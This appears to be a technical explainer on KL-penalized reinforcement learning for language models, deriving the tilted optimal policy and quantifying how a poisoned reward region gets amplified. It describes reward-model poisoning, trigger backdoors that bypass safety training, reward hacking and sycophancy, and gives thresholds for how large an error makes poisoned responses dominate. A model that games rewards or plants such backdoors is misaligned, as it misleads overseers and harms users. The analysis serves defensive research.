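# How a KL penalty limits or amplifies a poisoned reward: exponential tilting of the reference policy

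## Training against a reward with a KL penalty, and what it means to poison the reward

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Many recipes also subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the version it was before reinforcement learning. Engineers call this a KL penalty because they measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard quantity from information theory.

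The scores may be wrong because an attacker tampered with the data behind them or because a bug inflates the scores of some class of answers. Training then makes the overscored responses more likely, while the penalty limits the increase. Their final probability depends on the size of the error, the weight of the penalty, and how often the starting model already wrote such responses.

### Policies and rewards

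A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for each. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response. For any prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over whole responses y, which reinforcement learning calls a policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice in treating the prompt as a single state and the whole response as a single action.

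The reward r(x, y) is harder to come by, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

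P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. The formula uses only the gaps between rewards for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those rewards changes nothing. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a version with four options instead of two. They then rescaled the reward model so that its scores on the starting model's outputs had mean 0 and variance 1.

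Some tasks need no reward model, because a program can check the answer. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives +1 to a mathematical answer equivalent to the reference answer and −1 to anything else. Its designers chose this rule because policies often exploit flaws in learned reward models. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open family of models, describes a separate checker for each domain: symbolic comparison for mathematics, test cases for code, and functions that test whether a response obeyed the constraints in its prompt. For chat, another language model scores the response between 0 and 1.

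### The objective, and a worked example of KL divergence

Whatever the source of the reward, the penalized objective has the same form:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward when prompts come from the training set and responses come from the policy π. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model, usually the one training starts from. The KL coefficient β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from it; a smaller β means a weaker penalty. The divergence itself is an average over responses that the trained policy writes:

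KL(π || π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose the reference policy gives 1% of its probability for one prompt to a marked group of responses and 99% to an unmarked group. A trained policy raises the marked group to 50% and keeps the proportions within each group the same. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.956 − 0.342, or about 1.61 nats.

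If the marked responses also score 1 point more than the others, the change in the objective follows directly.

| New probability of the marked group | KL (nats) | Gain in average reward | Change in objective, β = 0.1 | Change in objective, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.09 | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.49 | +0.33 | −1.12 |
| 99% | 4.50 | 0.98 | +0.53 | −3.52 |

At β = 0.1, the policy does best by giving the group almost all of the probability. At β = 1, it does best by raising the group's probability only slightly, to a little under 3%. Even giving the group all of the probability produces a KL divergence of only ln(100), or 4.61 nats, because the reference policy already gave the group 1%. The divergence would be infinite if the policy gave any probability to a response that had none under the reference policy. It also depends on the order of the two policies, and averaging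 over the reference policy's responses instead would change the 1.61 nats to 0.64.

Training code cannot sum over every possible response, so it estimates the KL divergence from the average log-ratio of the responses the model sampled. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training usually applies the reward model's score at the end of the response and spreads the penalty over its tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the popular algorithm GRPO adds the penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

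### Where the penalty came from, and why some recipes omit it

Distrust of the reward was one early reason for using a KL penalty. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) wanted a network trained on melodies to follow some rules of music theory while retaining what it had learned from real melodies. They borrowed from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying near a prior policy, and noted that hand-made rewards often cannot be fully trusted. Multiplying their objective, E[r]/c − KL, by c gives the form above, with c in place of β.

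Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to large language models and human preferences. They used the penalty to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model was valid, and to preserve variety. In their style tasks, labelers judged only style, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent. Without it, a model trained for positive sentiment answered one prompt with the same gibberish twice, including the phrase "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

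Even a better reward would not have removed the need for a term like the KL penalty. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that even with a perfect reward, maximizing reward alone has a degenerate solution that puts all probability on the top-scoring response. With the penalty, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β).

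Several recent recipes nevertheless drop the KL penalty. The DAPO team argued that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. The Olmo 3 team called removing the penalty common practice and reported no over-optimization or instability as a result. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, reports dropping the penalty because the reference model did not fit in the memory of two GPUs. Other recipes keep the penalty and tune its strength. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better.

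The case for omitting the KL penalty is strongest when a program checks the answer. Ackermann and colleagues warn that omitting it can cause problems when the score comes from a reward model or a language-model judge. But about a fifth of the prompts in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning for its reasoning models are chat prompts, which a judge scores, and the recipe has no KL term for those either. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) objects on theoretical grounds that the optimal policy is degenerate without KL regularization. Actual runs stop short of that optimum, which is one reason they can omit the penalty and still produce usable models.

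### Poisoned regions and reward errors

Take one prompt x and let A be a set of possible responses to it. Somebody or something has changed the scores on A and left the rest alone:

corrupted reward = r(x, y) + δ if y is in A, and r(x, y) otherwise

A is the poisoned region, and δ is the reward error, the amount by which the corrupted reward exceeds the clean one. The clean reward is the one the developer would have had without the corruption, and it may itself be a rough proxy for what the developer wants. If DAPO's checker accepted a certain kind of wrong answer, δ would be 2 on those answers, since their score would go from −1 to +1. A and δ may differ from prompt to prompt, and A may be empty for most prompts.

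The definition adapts one from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which gives every state of an environment a true reward and an observed reward. A corruption function maps the true reward to the observed one, changing it in some states but not others. In one of the paper's examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race. That loop had a high observed reward but a true reward of zero. The same definition covers software bugs, faulty sensors and an agent that hijacks its own reward signal.

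Random noise is a different matter. Human labels contain plenty of it: in the sentiment task of Ziegler and colleagues, two labelers picked the same best continuation out of four only 38% of the time, against 25% by chance. Suppose 10% of pairwise labels flip at random. A true reward gap of 2 should produce an 88% preference, the flips bring it down to about 80%, and the fitted gap shrinks to 1.4. All the other gaps shrink too, and no chosen set of responses overtakes the rest. Collecting more labels steadies the estimate. It does nothing for a corrupted reward, which Everitt and colleagues call the harder problem because the observed score may be biased. (With few labels, some noise does survive as small fixed errors in the reward model. From then on those act like any other reward error.)

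*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) contrasts random corruption with an adversary who selects which comparisons to corrupt, and notes that flipped preferences affect the policy only through training. The attacker therefore does not set δ directly. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this process. The attacker adds preference pairs to a dataset, and the developer fits a Bradley-Terry reward to the mixture, then trains a KL-penalized policy on that reward. The attacker looks for the smallest addition that brings the policy within a set distance of a chosen target.

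The target often involves a trigger. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes attacks in which a few poisoned examples teach the reward model to misjudge prompts that contain a particular phrase, and later training embeds the effect in the language model. Rando and Tramèr used the word "SUDO" as the trigger in one such attack. A contains the harmful answers on prompts with the trigger and is empty on all others. Training without a reward model is also vulnerable. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of toxic data in the training set of a verifier-based method was enough to implant a trigger that bypasses safety training.

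### Planted and accidental errors

In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, a code change accidentally flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Flipping the reward alone would normally have produced nonsense, but with both flipped, the model stayed close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even for innocent prompts. The team was asleep and found out when training had finished. The penalty worked as designed, keeping the output fluent while the flipped reward pushed the model toward the text that labelers rated lowest.

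In the other, less obvious case, labelers comparing summaries seem to have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. With training, the share of news summaries that opened with the article's first three words rose from 10.4% to 77.6%. For Reddit posts, it rose from 1.3% to 28.3%. It is debatable whether this counts as a reward error, since copying is an easy way to be accurate and nobody had told the labelers to penalize it. But the labelers also preferred the model's news summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, which Ziegler and colleagues interpret as a mismatch between the quality they wanted and the quality the labelers judged.

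Researchers call this reward hacking, in which the policy exploits inaccuracies in the reward and learns behavior that the developer did not intend. The objective J contains the corrupted reward, β and π_ref, but no term for the cause of the corruption. Two training runs that share all three therefore have the same best policy, even if the error was deliberate in one and accidental in the other. This makes experiments on reward hacking evidence about poisoning, at least about how a policy responds to an error of a given size.

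They are weaker evidence about which errors to expect. An accidental flaw is discovered when the policy happens to exploit it, whereas an attacker can tie A to a phrase that ordinary testing never includes. An attacker can also corrupt the scores of responses that the reference policy already writes often. The penalty gives little protection in that case, because it was meant to keep the policy near those responses on the assumption that their rewards were valid.

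A successful corruption also does not guarantee a visible result. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. One in ten preference pairs carried a planted preference for hostile remarks about AI whenever a trigger appeared. The models learned the preference, but the attack produced the remarks in only 30% of cases for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. A preference compares the probabilities of two responses, so a response can rise from one in a billion to one in a million, overtake its rival, and still almost never appear.

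So the existence of a corrupted score settles rather little. Given that some outputs carry one, how often will the trained model produce them?

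## The best policy under the penalty is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β)

The penalized objective has exactly one best policy, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra. The derivation is the same for a clean reward and a corrupted one. Tan and Hong (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the form of the optimum comes from the objective itself, not from the training algorithm.

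### Deriving the optimum

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective at that prompt is an average over responses that the policy π writes:

J(π) = E[r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward fits inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β E[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)))]

This would be a KL divergence times −β if the denominator summed to 1 over all responses. Its actual sum is

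Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

which is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. Dividing by Z gives a proper probability distribution, the exponential tilt of the reference policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now put Z π*(y) in place of the denominator. The factor Z comes out of the logarithm as a constant, and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the same derivation in an appendix. The last step relies on Gibbs' inequality, which is the fact that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. This follows from ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*(y)/π(y) and averaging over π turns the left side into −KL(π || π*), and the right side is at most zero because the probabilities in π* sum to 1.

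Since β log Z does not depend on π, the objective is highest when KL(π || π*) is zero. So π* is the only optimum, and its value is β log Z. Every other policy falls short by a known amount:

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π || π*)

This divergence measures the distance to the optimum, whereas the one in the penalty measures the distance to the reference policy.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) also derives the result without calculus and states that it requires Z to be finite. Z is finite whenever the set of responses is finite or the reward has an upper bound. The maximum is over all probability distributions, including some that a given network cannot represent, so training may not reach π*.

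### Three responses at two strengths of penalty

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy rarely produces the one with reward 2.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 70% | 40.0% | 0.4% |
| Detailed | 1 | 25% | 38.9% | 8.4% |
| Flattering | 2 | 5% | 21.1% | 91.2% |

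At β = 1, the three weights π_ref exp(r/β) are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which sum to Z = 1.75. At β = 0.25, the exponents are four times as large, so the weights become 0.70, 13.6 and 149, and Z = 163.

The detailed response, which has a reward of 1, gains probability under the stronger penalty (β = 1) and loses it under the weaker one (β = 0.25). The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, which exceeds 1 only if the response's reward is above β log Z, the optimal value of the penalized objective. That threshold is 0.56 at β = 1 and 1.27 at β = 0.25.

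The shortfall identity gives the amount by which any other policy falls short of the optimum. At β = 1, a policy that always gives the flattering response falls 1.55 short, while the reference policy falls only 0.21 short. At β = 0.25, the reference policy falls 0.92 short and the always-flattering policy only 0.02, so a policy with no variety in its responses is nearly as good as the optimum by this objective.

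As β grows without limit, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response, so the optimum approaches the reference policy. As β approaches zero, the weight of the highest-reward responses relative to any other response grows as exp(gap/β), where gap is the difference in reward. The optimum therefore approaches the reference policy restricted to the highest-reward responses, in their original proportions. The average reward rises steadily as β falls. In the example, it is 0.35 under the reference policy, 0.81 at β = 1 and 1.91 at β = 0.25, and it approaches 2 as β approaches zero.

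The small-β limit differs from having no penalty. When β is zero, any distribution over the highest-reward responses is optimal, including one that always gives the same response. Korbak's blog post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* shows samples from a model trained without a penalty, with a reward of 1 for any text containing "Paris". One mention earned the full reward, but the model learned to repeat the word as often as possible. Under a very small penalty, the best policy would have produced ordinary text from the reference model, restricted to passages that mention Paris.

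### Ratios, constants, zeros and prompts

Z cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared as a ratio:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₀) = (π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₀)) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₀))/β)

For a given β, the ratio of two responses' probabilities depends only on their ratio under the reference policy and their difference in reward, so other responses don't affect it. In the example, the flattering response is one fourteenth as likely as the plain one under the reference policy. At β = 1, a reward gap of 2 multiplies that ratio by 7.4, to about one half. At β = 0.25, the same gap multiplies the reference ratio by nearly 3,000, making the flattering response 213 times as likely as the plain one.

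Adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt multiplies each weight and Z by exp(c/β), so the policy stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any shift that depends only on the prompt. It therefore doesn't matter that preference data leave this constant undetermined.

A response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability after the tilt, at any finite reward, because the tilt only multiplies. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, make this point about a training method whose target is an exponential tilt of a frozen reference policy. The method can preserve or reweight the kinds of output already present in the reference policy, but cannot add new ones. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so true zeros are rare. Because the multiplier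 can be very large, a response that is very unlikely under the reference policy may become common.

Finally, each prompt has its own tilt and its own Z. The objective averages over prompts without tying their policies together, so the optimum for one prompt depends only on the rewards and reference probabilities for that prompt. If an attacker corrupts the scores only where a trigger phrase appears, the best policy for every other prompt is exactly what it would have been. (A real network shares its weights across prompts, so some of the effect may spread in practice.)

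### From whole responses to next tokens

The formula assigns a probability to a complete response, but a language model has to choose one token at a time. To get from one to the other, add up π* over all the responses that begin with a given prefix s. The total depends on how well those responses score, which the soft value function summarizes:

V(s) = β log E[exp(r/β) | s]

Here the average is over the ways the reference policy would complete the prefix. Before the first token, V equals β log Z, and for a finished response it equals the reward. Dividing the total for the prefix plus one more token a by the total for the prefix alone gives the next-token rule:

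π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((V(s, a) − V(s))/β)

Each token's probability therefore rises or falls according to how much the token changes the soft value. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent rule from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a position to the values of the positions that can follow. Multiplying the token probabilities across a response recovers the original tilt, because the intermediate values cancel.

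Suppose the plain response in the example begins with "No" and the other two begin with "Yes". The reference policy starts with "Yes" 30% of the time, and those responses score 1.17 on average. At β = 0.25 the soft value after "Yes" is 1.57, between that average and the maximum of 2, because exponentiation gives higher-scoring completions extra weight. The soft value before the first token is 1.27, so the probability of "Yes" becomes 0.30 × exp((1.57 − 1.27)/0.25), or 99.6%. After "Yes", the probability of the flattering completion rises from 17% to 92%. Only finished responses are scored, but the probability of "Yes" more than triples because of the responses it leads to, and a corrupted score can change the first token in the same way.

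*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) studies the case where the reward is the reference model's own log-probability for the response. The tilt then raises each response's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalizes. Applying the same power to each next-token distribution during generation takes less compute, but it does not give the same result because it adjusts each token by its own probability alone.

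For example, suppose β = 1, so the power is 2, and there are two possible first tokens, each with a 50% chance. One has a single possible continuation, and the other has ten equally likely ones. Squaring the first-token probabilities and renormalizing leaves them at 50% each. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives 0.25 to the single response and 10 × 0.05², or 0.025, to the other ten combined, so after renormalizing, the token with one continuation has a 91% chance. Tomihari and Sato prove that the gap between the two methods depends on how spread out the continuations are, which no rule can take into account without information about what may follow.

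Computing V exactly requires summing over every possible continuation. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum by adjusting the network's next-token probabilities on sampled responses. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes token-by-token models in general as samplers that replace intractable conditional probabilities with learned ones.

### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood (how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true), then renormalizes to get the posterior. In this reading, the possible responses are the hypotheses, π_ref is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and π* is the posterior. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, the likelihood is the probability that the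 text is inoffensive, and π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so reading exp(r/β) as a probability requires rewards of zero or less. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward ensures this without changing the policy. This shift also suggests a way to sample from π* without training: draw a response from the reference policy, keep it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), and otherwise try again. In the three-response example, this would keep 24% of draws at β = 1 and 5.5% at β = 0.25. Korbak and colleagues count ordinary filtering, which discards a model's unacceptable outputs, as the simplest method of this kind.

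Training corresponds to variational inference, which searches a family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Dividing the objective by β gives log Z − KL(π || π*), known in statistics as the evidence lower bound. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which applies the result to agents built on black-box models, describes the proof as mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference.

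The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty preserves fluency and variety, since a posterior keeps whatever features of the prior the evidence does not contradict. It also distinguishes specifying the wrong target from approximating the right one badly. A corrupted reward makes the target wrong because it acts as false evidence, and Bayes' rule updates on false evidence in the same way as on true evidence. A better optimizer would then bring the policy closer to the wrong posterior.

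Commenters on Korbak's post disagreed about whether developers should want the posterior. One argued that a model should usually give the answer that looks best, that staying near the original distribution is more of a hack, and that developers who want variety should put it in the reward. Another replied that if good feedback on hard questions never becomes available, staying close to existing data protects against optimizing bad feedback. The reply is somewhat persuasive for a poisoned reward, but it assumes that the existing data do not already favor the poisoned responses.

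Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. They also say it does not yet explain why average reward in one set of RLHF experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The tilt partly explains this. For large β, the gain in average reward is about v/β and the divergence is about v/(2β²), where v is the variance of the reward under the reference policy, so the gain is about √(2v × KL). But this relationship holds across optimal policies at different values of β, whereas the experiments tracked policies during training, which may not have been optimal for any β.

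The equivalence is also less direct when the policy interacts with something unpredictable, such as a search engine or a person. In Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), inference is exact when each action has a certain result, as adding a token to a text does. When results depend on chance, simple conditioning is too optimistic. For example, at β = 1, if an action earns 10 with a 10% chance and otherwise nothing, conditioning on a good outcome values it at log(0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9), or 7.7. That is more than a certain reward of 5, although the action earns only 1 on average. The tutorial corrects this by holding the environment's odds fixed and letting inference change only the policy. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) objects that treating reinforcement learning as inference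 can neglect exploration, which means trying actions to learn about them. For a language model with a fixed reward, this affects whether training finds π*, but doesn't change π* itself.

### An old formula, run forward and backward

The formula has the same form as a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution in physics, where the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). Here the energy is the negative of the reward, the temperature is β, and the starting weights come from the reference policy. Statisticians call this construction an exponential family, a set of distributions made by multiplying a fixed base by exp(parameter × statistic) and renormalizing. In this case the statistic is the reward and the parameter is 1/β.

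Dymetman traces the later history through control theory, where Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 independently derived exponential policies from KL-type costs. In 2010, Ziebart derived the version with a uniform reference policy, for which the KL penalty reduces to a bonus for entropy, or randomness. Levine unified much of this work under the name control as inference. By Dymetman's account, researchers who fine-tune language models then largely rediscovered these results independently.

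Direct preference optimization runs the formula backward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The sum in Z(x) is too large to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)))

Rafailov and colleagues therefore adjust the policy until this expression fits the human choices, without sampling new responses. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the log-ratio can represent any reward up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Tampered preferences still imply a corrupted reward even without a separate reward model, but that reward exists only as a difference between the log-probabilities of the policy and the reference policy.

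The backward formula works on any policy that has reached the optimum. In the three-response example at β = 1, the flattering response rose from 5% to 21.1%, a log-ratio of 1.44, and the plain one fell from 70% to 40.0%, a log-ratio of −0.56. These log-ratios differ by 2.00, which is the original reward gap. Someone with access to both models and the value of β could recover the reward gaps, including any that an attacker planted, but would need a clean reward for comparison to tell which ones were errors.

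## How a reward error on one region changes the optimal policy

Suppose one prompt has a clean reward r and a poisoned reward that adds δ to r for every response in the poisoned region A. Each reward has its own optimal policy, with the same β and reference policy. Let p be the probability of A under the optimal policy for the clean reward, and q its probability under the optimal policy for the poisoned reward.

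### The log-odds rise by δ/β

Under the corrupted reward, a response in A has the weight π_ref exp((r + δ)/β), which is its clean weight times e^(δ/β). All other responses keep their clean weights. The poisoned optimum is therefore the clean optimum tilted a second time. Before renormalizing, the region has a total of p e^(δ/β) and everything else has 1 − p, so

q = p e^(δ/β) / (1 − p + p e^(δ/β))

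Dividing q by 1 − q removes the denominator:

q/(1 − q) = e^(δ/β) × p/(1 − p)

The log-odds of the region therefore rise by exactly δ/β, whatever p is and whatever the other responses score.

In the earlier three-response example, suppose the flattering response has a clean reward of 0.5 and a reward error of 1.5 raises it to 2. At β = 1, the optimal policy under the clean reward gives the response a probability of 5.6%, and the error shifts its log-odds by 1.5, which raises the probability to 21.1%. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.25 lowers the probability under the clean reward to 2.5%, but it increases the log-odds shift to 6, which raises the probability under the corrupted reward to 91.2%.

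The formula also holds for a negative δ. Since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, an attacker who lowers the scores of all refusals by 1 gets the same policy as one who raises the scores of all other responses by 1.

### Two limits on the multiplier

The ratio q/p is how many times more often the poisoned optimum produces the region than the clean optimum does. For a positive δ, it cannot exceed e^(δ/β), because the denominator in the formula for q is at least 1. It also cannot exceed 1/p, because q is a probability. The smaller of these limits is never more than twice the true ratio, so it is a good rough estimate. If p is one in a million, q is about 150 in a million when e^(δ/β) is 150, and close to 1 when e^(δ/β) is a billion.

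Real errors are seldom the same size everywhere. If the error e(y) varies from one response to the next, the poisoned optimum multiplies each clean probability by exp(e(y)/β) and divides by the average of exp(e/β) under the clean optimum. The numerator is at most exp(max e/β) and the average is at least exp(min e/β), so no response becomes more than

exp((max e − min e)/β)

times as likely, or less likely by more than the same factor. The log-odds of any set of responses move by at most the range of the error divided by β. An error of 5 on every response has a range of zero and no effect. An error that runs from −0.2 to 0.3 can multiply a probability by up to e⁵, or 148, at β = 0.1.

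Privacy researchers use the same inequality to prove differential privacy, a guarantee that an algorithm's output would be nearly as likely if any one record in its data were added or removed. McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism (2007) achieves this by choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(εu/(2Δu)), where u is the option's score, Δu is the most that one record can change any score, and ε is the privacy level. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, observe that the KL-regularized optimum differs from this mechanism only by the factor π_ref. If one record can change any reward by at most Δr, sampling a response from the optimum is differentially private with ε = 2Δr/β (they write η for β), for any reference policy. The factor of 2 arises because one record might raise some rewards by Δr and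 lower others by Δr, a range of 2Δr.

This also limits what one poisoned record can do. If a record can change any score by at most 0.01 and β is 0.1, it can change the probability of any set of responses by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. These factors multiply across records, so the limit for an attacker who controls 50 of them is e¹⁰, about 22,000, which is too large to offer much protection. Zhang and colleagues also show that the guarantee holds approximately for an imperfectly trained policy. If every log-probability is within some margin of the optimum's, ε rises by at most twice that margin.

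### Prior mass and the clean deficit

The probability p already reflects the clean reward. If that reward is low on the region, p may be far below the prior mass, which is the region's probability under the reference policy. Restating the result in terms of prior mass is useful because developers can sample from the reference policy, but they cannot sample from the clean optimum without a clean reward.

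The odds of A under the clean optimum are its prior odds times the ratio of two averages of exp(r/β), one over the reference policy's responses inside A and the other over those outside. Define the clean deficit as

g = β log E[exp(r/β) | outside A] − β log E[exp(r/β) | inside A]

Each term is a soft value like the one used for next tokens. If every response outside A scores 1 and every response inside scores 0, then g is 1 at any β. The clean reward lowers the region's log-odds by g/β and the error raises them by δ/β, so

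log-odds of q = log-odds of prior mass + (δ − g)/β

Suppose the prior mass is 1% and g = 1. At β = 0.1, the clean optimum would produce the region about once in 2.2 million responses. With three sizes of error, the poisoned optimum produces it this often:

| β | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.083% | 1% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.007% | 1% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.00005% | 1% | 99.6% |

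An error of δ = 0.5 leaves the region's scores below the rest, so weakening the penalty makes the poisoned responses less common. An error of 1 cancels the region's deficit, g = 1, and the region keeps its prior mass at every β. A weaker penalty makes the poisoned responses more common only when δ exceeds g, so raising β is a defense only in that case. For an error of 0.5, raising β from 0.1 to 1 would make them about 90 times more common.

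Even when a region is diluted relative to the reference policy, any positive reward error makes it more likely than under the clean optimum. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 multiplies its probability by 148, from 0.46 per million responses to 68 per million. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training image generators, traces reward hacking to pairs of outputs that the proxy reward ranks in the wrong order, and treats the proxy as reliable where its ranking is right. An error of 0.5 is smaller than the region's reward deficit of 1, so it leaves the ranking intact and would pass that test despite the 148-fold increase. Whether 68 per million is acceptable depends on what the responses do.

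Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same condition for a model that agrees with users' false beliefs. Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a large value means a weak penalty. They split the responses to a prompt into those that agree with the false belief and those that correct it, and average the exponentiated reward over each group. Training amplifies agreement if and only if the agreeing group has the higher average. When the learned reward overrates agreement by δ, this condition becomes δ > g.

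They also measured how often real reward models meet a simpler version of this condition. For each question containing a false belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. To test optimization, they drew N answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As N increased, the share of agreeing answers rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest. The direction of the change matches the formula in both groups, although this procedure is not KL-penalized training and comparing plain averages is exact only when the penalty is strong.

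Shapira and colleagues use the same analysis to derive a repair. They subtract a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response to keep agreement from rising above its rate under the reference policy, and they prove which penalty changes the optimal policy least. In the notation here, it is max(0, δ − g). This penalty stops the amplification but doesn't remove the error. With δ = 1.5 and g = 1, it is 0.5 and returns the region's probability to 1%, while the clean optimum at β = 0.1 would have almost eliminated the region.

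### When the deficit depends on β

In the table, g stays at 1 because responses within each group score the same. When scores vary within a group, g changes with β. Under a very strong penalty, g is the difference between the two groups' average clean rewards. As β approaches zero, g becomes the difference between their highest clean rewards, because exponentiation gives the best responses nearly all the weight.

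A region can therefore be amplified at one penalty strength and diluted at another. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, and the numbers below are added to illustrate it. Region A has a prior mass of 1%, and every response in it has a corrupted score of 1. Outside A, 999 responses in 1,000 score 0 and one in 1,000 scores 2. The optimal policy under the poisoned reward gives A 2.7% of the probability at β = 1 and 6.1% at β = 0.2. At β = 0.1, A's share falls to 0.05% because most of the probability has moved to the rare responses that score 2. A's share is above its prior mass for every β greater than about 0.145 and below it for every smaller β.

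A strong penalty can also dilute the region while a weak one amplifies it. This happens if a few responses in A have extremely high corrupted scores and the rest have low ones. A developer who sees the bad behavior decline under a strong penalty therefore cannot assume that it would keep declining at a lower β.

For a small change in β there is a simpler test. Shapira and colleagues prove that the rate at which the region's probability rises with 1/β is

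q(1 − q) × (average corrupted reward inside A − average corrupted reward outside A)

with both averages taken over the responses of the current optimum. Unlike g, these averages need no clean reward. Someone with samples from a well-trained policy, their scores and a way to recognize the region could tell whether weakening the penalty slightly would make the region more common.

### The takeover threshold

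The region reaches half of all responses when the log-odds of q are zero, which happens at

δ = g + β log((1 − prior mass)/prior mass)

At β = 0.1, a region with a prior mass of 1% needs an error 0.46 larger than its deficit to take half of the optimal policy's mass. A region with a prior mass of one in a million needs an error 1.38 larger than its deficit. The second region is 10,000 times rarer, but the attacker has to add only another 0.92 to its score. Rarity in the reference policy protects a region only in proportion to the logarithm of that rarity, and a smaller β reduces the protection further.

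Solving for β instead gives the penalty strength at which a given error takes over:

β = (δ − g) / log((1 − prior mass)/prior mass)

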